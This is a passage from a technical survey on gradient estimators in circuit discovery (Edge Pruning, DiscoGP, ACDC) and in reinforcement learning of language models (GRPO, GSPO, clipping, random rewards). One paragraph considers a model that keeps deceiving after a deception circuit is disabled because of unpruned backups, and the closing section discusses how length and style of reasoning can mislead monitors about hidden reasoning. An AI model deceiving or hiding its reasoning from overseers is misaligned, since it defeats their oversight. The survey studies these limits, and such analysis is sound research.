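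With hard switches in the forward pass, researchers still have to choose a final circuit. After training, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes that exactly reaches a target loss, which sometimes differs substantially from the number left when training ended. They also have to rescale the finished circuit's outputs, because its probabilities are often badly calibrated.

They tune eight settings, including the width of the pseudo-derivative, with 256 pruning runs for every pair of model and task. Early runs are poor and later ones much better. Their main result is that circuits in weight-sparse models are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The tuning makes this comparison fairer, but the pruning still leaves some nodes that hardly affect the loss. If it leaves more of them in ordinary models, part of the 16-fold difference comes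 from the pruning method.

None of these papers reports how much worse a circuit performs after its soft switches are rounded to hard ones. The published scores are for the final circuits, so they include any loss in performance from rounding but don't show how large it is.

### Tests against known circuits

The cleanest test uses Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines which edges matter, so one can measure precision (the share of found edges that are in the true circuit) and recall (the share of true edges that were found). Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on transformers compiled from two programs, one that computes the fraction of x's seen so far and one that reverses a list. Edge Pruning had 100% precision and recall on both.

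This shows that the bias of hard concrete switches needn't cause errors, but two tiny models are a weak test. Redundancy makes rounding hard, and a compiled program probably has little of it. The list-reversing model also needed 6,000 training steps instead of 720, because it was easy to set the penalty too high or too low. In a model whose circuit is unknown, nobody could check the penalty by comparing the result with the correct circuit.

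For GPT-2 small, the closest thing to a known correct circuit is one that researchers worked out by hand. Edge Pruning matched the manual components slightly better than ACDC, a search method without trained switches, on the indirect object task, but slightly worse on a task that asks for a year later than a given one. Manual circuits may themselves be wrong, because researchers usually remove one part at a time and can miss interactions.

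### Different seeds, different circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits were nearly the same size and reproduced the model's answers about equally well, but their edges differed. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, a measure that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also uses. Overlaps were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. At an overlap of 0.6, two circuits of equal size each lack a quarter of the other's edges.

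This spread makes comparisons between tasks harder to interpret. In CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model, Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating true-or-false expressions when the prompt gives an instruction, and one of 1,464 edges when it gives worked examples. The paper concludes that the model relies on shared mechanisms, because the two circuits have 653 edges in common. Those edges make up 63% of the smaller circuit, but the overlap as defined above is only 0.35. Without several seeds for each kind of prompt, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompts and how much from the method.

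The results also depend on the strength of the penalty, λ. When Cao and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 125, parsing accuracy fell from 86.9% to 74.5% and the score for recognising names fell from 87.9 to 50.7. For their map of layers, they used the largest λ that kept each task close to its fine-tuned accuracy. By their figures, this was 25 for parts of speech and parsing but 5 for names, so the map compares circuits found under different penalties.

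### Search without switches

ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes those whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it uses the model's gradient to estimate the effect of removing each edge, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates. These estimates are linear extrapolations from the intact model, so EAP makes the same kind of approximation as the straight-through estimator, although it doesn't train anything.

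Both methods also handle redundant parts poorly. In the two-part example, ACDC would remove whichever part it reached first and keep the other. EAP would give both parts a score of zero, because neither matters while the other works, and could drop both.

On the indirect object task with 200 examples, Bhaskar and colleagues compared circuits that leave out 96.6% of edges. They measured the KL divergence between each circuit's predictions and the model's, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

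| Method | KL divergence | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 |

Gao and colleagues likewise found much smaller circuits by training switches than by ranking nodes with gradients. This advantage is probably real, because training accounts for how parts work together.

DiscoGP's lead over ACDC is harder to interpret. On the indirect object task, DiscoGP's edge circuit was right 100% of the time and ACDC's 51.6%, about the same as guessing between two names. But Yu and colleagues tested both circuits with missing edges set to zero, whereas ACDC had chosen its edges by replacing missing ones with outputs from altered prompts. They prefer zero because the replacement outputs still carry much of the original information. On this task, their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.996. That is a reasonable objection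 to ACDC's method, but the gap doesn't measure the benefit of training switches, because ACDC's circuit was chosen under one condition and tested under another.

Li and Janson show that the loss depends heavily on what replaces the missing parts. They replace each one with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and train these constants together with the switches, whereas *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, fits them beforehand. For circuits of 1,000 edges, these constants lowered the loss by 62% compared with average outputs and by 32% compared with outputs from altered prompts. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constants may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use.

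### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

Li and Janson also propose a new estimator, uniform gradient sampling. Let f(z) be the loss as a function of one switch, with the others held fixed. The estimator should give f(1) − f(0), and

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(z) dz, integrated from 0 to 1.

The average slope over uniformly random z therefore equals the exact difference, however curved the loss is. If θ is the current probability that a part belongs in the circuit, the method draws such a z with probability θ(1 − θ) and otherwise sets the switch to 0 or 1. It computes the gradient only from the fractional draws. Some bias remains because other switches may be fractional at the same time.

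On both tasks tested and with every substitute, uniform sampling found circuits with lower loss than hard concrete switches did at the same number of edges. Both methods selected from the same edges and used the same form of penalty, but they draw fractions at different rates in the forward pass, so the gain could come from the draws as well as from the lower bias. The comparison measures only loss, so it doesn't show whether the two methods select different edges. Gao and colleagues report that hard concrete switches failed to beat their pseudo-derivative for pruning, but give no figures.

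None of these studies changes only the estimator. An experiment that did could draw every switch as 0 or 1 in the forward pass and compare straight-through, ReinMax and a score-function estimator with a good baseline, keeping the model, task, substitutes, penalty and rounding rule the same. Running a dozen seeds for each estimator would show how much the circuits vary even when the estimator doesn't change. The experiment could also include a compiled model with one component deliberately duplicated, where the correct circuit is known to contain either copy but not both.

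### Why a part may be missing

A part can be absent from a circuit because it was one of several interchangeable parts and the penalty left only one, or because its switch stalled and rounding removed it. The evidence for interchangeable parts is much stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues ran 12 seeds and got different circuits that worked equally well. They also found edges whose removal hurts the circuit but not the full model, as one would expect if the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. Stalled switches could still account for some of the variation between seeds.

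The only evidence for stalling is indirect and comes from the range of cut-offs in Edge Pruning and the shifting number of nodes in Gao and colleagues' method. Neither paper counts the stalled switches or tests whether rounding them differently would change the interpretation of the circuit.

Redundant parts can also survive pruning. In Gao and colleagues' circuit for counting nested brackets, one attention layer mostly amplifies a signal from an earlier one. Pruning kept both layers because a switch can delete a part but can't amplify another to compensate. The researchers rescaled the earlier signal and then removed the later layer by hand.

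An analyst can check for training errors by flipping each switch of a finished circuit in turn. If a flip lowers the loss plus penalty, training or rounding introduced an error. In the two-part example, both bad outcomes fail this test, and the circuit with one part passes. The test takes 32,491 evaluations for GPT-2 small, which is practical because the model is frozen. If circuits from several seeds all pass but still differ, redundancy becomes the more likely explanation.

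Capturing redundant components calls for a different loss. DiscoGP adds a term that penalises the mask if the rest of the model can still do the task, which encourages the circuit to include backup components. On a test of grammatical agreement, the model scored 26% with DiscoGP's circuit removed and 55% with ACDC's removed. On the indirect object task, removing either circuit left the model close to guessing, so the term's benefit varies by task.

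Such backups would matter for the safety uses that Gao and colleagues have in mind, including studies of deception and refusal. If the penalty had dropped a backup from a small deception circuit, the model could still deceive after a team disabled that circuit, and the team might wrongly conclude that it couldn't. The team would have to test the whole model with the circuit disabled, because the circuit's own accuracy wouldn't show whether a backup exists.

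## Reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning changes how a language model writes, whereas circuit discovery leaves the model unchanged. At each step of generating text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, samples one and adds it to the text, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 discrete choices. To train a model to reason, researchers usually have a program check its final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The checker provides no gradient to backpropagate, so training uses the score-function estimator.

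Many people read a model's written reasoning as evidence of how it thinks. The rule that updates the model can affect the length, apparent confidence and style of that reasoning.

### The objective and the unbiased update

The usual objective is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(q, o)],

where q is a question and o is an answer that the model samples. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive the main training methods from this one objective. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score-function gradient is

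∇J = E[(R − b) Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)].

Every token in an answer gets the same weight, R − b, called the advantage. This is crude, because one slip near the end lowers the weight of all the good steps before it. But it is unbiased, because good steps also appear in correct answers and are reinforced on average. Below, an update rule is biased if its average differs from ∇J, which weights every question equally and does not weight answers by length.

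### What PPO and GRPO change

Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so PPO, the method that Havrylov and colleagues used for their tree parser, takes several steps on the same batch. After the first step, the model π differs from the model π_old that wrote the answers. PPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage A by the ratio r = π/π_old of the token's probabilities under the two models, and maximises

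min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

often with ε = 0.2. A token with a positive advantage then stops getting a gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping keeps one batch from changing the model too much, but it biases the update because the terms it drops aren't a random selection. It has no effect on the first step after sampling, when every ratio is 1.

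PPO usually estimates the baseline b with a second network, whose errors can add bias. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no second network. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

It then averages PPO's clipped terms over the tokens of each answer, which divides the answer's gradient by its length.

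The two divisions cause bias, but subtracting the group mean is harmless, even though the mean includes the answer's own reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the subtraction gives an unbiased estimate multiplied by the constant (G − 1)/G.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model. In a group of 16, the standard deviation is 0.50 if eight answers are right and 0.24 if only one is, so the harder question counts about twice as much. With large groups, the division amounts to changing the objective. If p is the chance of a right answer, dividing the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so the update could be called unbiased for maximising the average of 2 arcsin √p.

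### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, the unbiased update gives every token in both answers a weight of −1. GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller weights, but tokens in the long answer are still penalized only a tenth as much. Among correct answers, GRPO instead favors short ones, whose tokens it reinforces most.

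The division can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model chooses among three complete answers with a softmax, and the average reward b is 0.5. GRPO in effect scores each answer by (R − b)/length, leaving out the standard deviation, which is the same for all three. The last two columns of the table show the average change in each answer's softmax score. A positive number means training raises the score.

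| Answer | Probability | Tokens | Unbiased update | Divided by length (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 400 | +0.250 | +1.00 |
| Short and wrong | 0.25 | 100 | −0.125 | −1.06 |
| Long and wrong | 0.25 | 1,000 | −0.125 | +0.06 |

The long wrong answer's GRPO score is −0.0005, which is better than the average of −0.00075, so training raises its probability.

Software for PPO often divides by length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found the division in all of them. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division changes nothing. As with the missing derivative in Gumbel-Rao, an analyst has to read the code to know which estimator was used to train a model.

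### Were longer answers a sign of reasoning?

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero directly from a base model, which had only learned to predict text. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning advanced reasoning, such as checking its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the length bias could also have contributed to the longer answers.

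They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, their version without the two divisions. Answers grew longer under both rules as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, incorrect answers were substantially shorter after Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give figures for them. This matched comparison of update rules doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once.

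Liu, Chen and colleagues do give figures for R1-Zero and the base model it came from, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics problems.

| Answers | Base model (characters) | R1-Zero (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |

The length bias doesn't explain these figures well. It favours short correct answers, yet correct answers grew eightfold in length, about as much as incorrect ones. R1-Zero also solves harder problems, which need longer answers. And a model that can't predict whether its answer will be correct may write long answers in both cases.

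The evidence on self-checking is also mixed. The base model wrote phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha!" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but on nearly half of the questions examined, its answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic game and varied which of its answers it learned from. When it learned only from its correct answers, the length of its answers hardly changed. When it also learned to avoid its incorrect answers, those eventually became much longer, as they did under GRPO. Samineni and colleagues attribute this to giving every token equal credit, combined with dividing by length. The unbiased update also gives every token equal credit, so equal credit alone isn't a bias, and the division is the more likely cause.

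### How large the effect is

The size of the effect depends on the model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared GRPO's averaging with a rule that gives equal weight to every token in a group of answers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's averaging and another method that divides by length both made training unstable and left incorrect answers much longer than correct ones. Training with either method was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning from a stronger model.

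Nohara and colleagues explain this by how much the answers to a single question varied in length at the start of training. The standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times the mean for the other model. If the answers in a group have similar lengths, dividing by length hardly changes their relative weights.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) add in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the effect depends on the share of correct answers, with high accuracy expected to make answers shorter and low accuracy to make them longer. They describe the overall impact in GRPO as "not very significant", because correct and incorrect answers contribute about equally to each step. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If 12 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so each set totals 6.9 in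 absolute value. The share of correct answers may therefore matter mainly because a model that is usually right mostly writes answers that training pushes to be shorter.

The effect is stronger in GSPO, a later method that replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer,

sᵢ = (π(oᵢ)/π_old(oᵢ))^(1/|oᵢ|),

where |oᵢ| is the answer's length. The exponent puts a factor of 1/|oᵢ| into the gradient, so GSPO has the same length bias, and it also clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Users commonly set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, which means that clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate, and they favour brevity. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with both methods, changing only the loss formula, and its answers became longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

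The paper's method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term in GSPO by the answer's length, which cancels the division by length. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on validation questions and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
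| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

One factor in the update rule therefore made the same starting model write answers 50 to 60% longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues take the faster growth as a sign of greater capability, and accuracy did rise with length in their experiments. Nohara and colleagues, however, found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% with answers of over 12,000. As length increased, its most common answer to each question kept getting more accurate, but its individual answers varied more.

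Other training choices can also reverse the trend in length. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's answers became shorter on one dataset but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added a harder one. Nohara and colleagues found that answers became shorter when they generated answers to 512 questions at a time and updated the model on 32 questions at a time. When they set both numbers to 64, so that each batch was used for a single update, answers became longer.

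### A conclusion that survived the check

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained models on only their correct answers or only their incorrect ones. They concluded that correct answers mainly help a model fit its training data, while incorrect ones help it generalise. Part of their evidence was that limiting answers to 8,192 tokens, the limit used in training, reduced accuracy more for the model trained on incorrect answers. GRPO's length bias could have caused this by making that model's answers longer, so they tested whether their finding depended on the bias.

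They therefore repeated the training with Liu, Chen and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they imposed the limit.

| Update rule | Trained on | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Incorrect answers | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Without length bias | Incorrect answers | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Without length bias | Correct answers | 3.70 | 2.56 |

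The conclusion holds on both competitions, although the gap between the two kinds of training is 21% smaller on AIME and 29% smaller on AMC. The bias may therefore account for part of the gap but not all of it. Mu and colleagues did not report the same check for their tests of generalisation.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer, including one decided by a coin flip. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 15 to 20 points or more.

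Rewarding answers by coin flip is an unusually direct test of whether an update rule is biased. The expected reward is 0.5 whatever the model writes, so the exact gradient is zero and any nonzero average update is bias. Dividing by length or by the standard deviation adds no bias here, because the reward is independent of the answer. Clipping can add bias, and Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to it.

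Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with ε = 0.2. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards push its probability up and down equally often until it crosses a limit. Above 0.6, clipping removes the upward pushes, so the remaining downward ones bring the probability back. Below 0.4, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the probability rises again. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only push this token up. On average, clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

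Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthened a habit in Qwen2.5-Math, which often solves problems by writing Python-style code without running it. They found such code in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, whatever the quality of the reward. Its answers were more accurate when they included code. Llama and OLMo models, which either lacked the habit or did worse with it, didn't benefit.

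### Memorised problems and low baselines

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens, but argue that the training helped Qwen recall answers it had memorised. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's rate was zero.

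They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that the gains on MATH-500 don't reflect a general improvement in reasoning. But it doesn't rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation, because a habit of writing code may help with word problems but not with evaluating a long expression.

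*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and reports layers that switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study sets out to show, since a stronger habit of writing code would also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

Some of the gain from random rewards may come from how researchers measured the starting point. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template. This 18.4-point difference is nearly as large as the 21.4-point gain from random rewards that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) quote in their critique of such baselines. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that much of the apparent improvement is adaptation to the template.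 A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to the critique, saying that a fair test must evaluate the original and trained models the same way, and one of the critics agreed that this would be ideal.

### Is clipping the cause?

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared update rules under random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which are closer to the plain score function, as theory predicts, but it could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards options that were likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. These results show that the update rule affects what is learned, but not that it reliably improves reasoning.

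In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the role of clipping, concluding that it gives no meaningful learning signal. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This calculation is weaker than it appears because it compares typical sizes, not averages. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, while the correction could point in a consistent direction. Noise 17 times as large as a consistent term averages down to that term's size after about 17², or 289, independent samples, and each batch in these runs had 2,048 answers. The calculation also treats the optimiser's learning rate as the step size of a much simpler update.

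Chen and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. Accuracy often rose even without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping isn't necessary for the gains. Clipping did have a consistent effect on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. On harder training problems, entropy could fall without any gain in accuracy.

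Chen and colleagues also saw gains in other model families. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150. QwQ-32B improved on AIME problems. The effect therefore isn't unique to Qwen2.5-Math, but the Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs that both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 were trained on MATH-500. They point out that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have been trained on the test, didn't improve, but the gains could still depend on memorisation even if memorisation alone doesn't produce them.

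They propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because these rewards mislabel fewer of the models' answers in a harmful way. If n of G answers are right, their formula for the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. This equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards leave nothing to improve the model. The formula may explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve. *Mirage or Method?* also links surprising results like these to models that can already solve the task when given several attempts, a pattern that any explanation should account for.

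Several findings are reasonably secure. Training with random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's measured score on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues reproduced this. The rewards contained no mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. MATH-500 is also a poor test for this model, given the evidence that it memorised problems and that the prompt template affects its score. It is still unclear what moves the model towards better answers. Oertell and colleagues' results suggest that the update rule is responsible, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that clipping is not, so the cause may be noise or another detail of GRPO. A better experiment would train one model with RLOO and with GRPO, with and without clipping, on many seeds, and test it on new problems using the same prompt before and after training.

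### What written reasoning can show about a model

Long reasoning is weak evidence that a model is thinking carefully. If a safety team found that one model wrote much more than another before refusing a dangerous request, the difference could come from the models' values or from a division by length in one training program. Short reasoning is also weak evidence that a model is hiding its reasoning, since a model trained with GSPO may write little because of its update rule.

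A model can also become more confident without learning anything about when it is right. Clipping made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more certain of its answers even when the rewards were random. Before trusting confident answers, a monitor should check how often such answers are correct on questions with known answers. Style can mislead too, since Qwen came to write code in nearly all its answers under rewards that didn't favour code.

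Tests on the finished model avoid part of this difficulty. If deleting or altering a reasoning step changes the answer, the model depends on that step, regardless of how it learned to write it. But such a test can't show why the model writes that way, or whether another model trained on the same rewards would do the same.

To find out, researchers could train copies of one model with GRPO, with Dr. GRPO, and with a single update per batch so that clipping never takes effect. They should use several seeds for each rule and compare right and wrong answers to the same questions separately. A run with random rewards would be a useful control, because the reward isn't needed to explain any habit that grows as much there as under real rewards. The retraining experiments described here used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the largest models is unknown.
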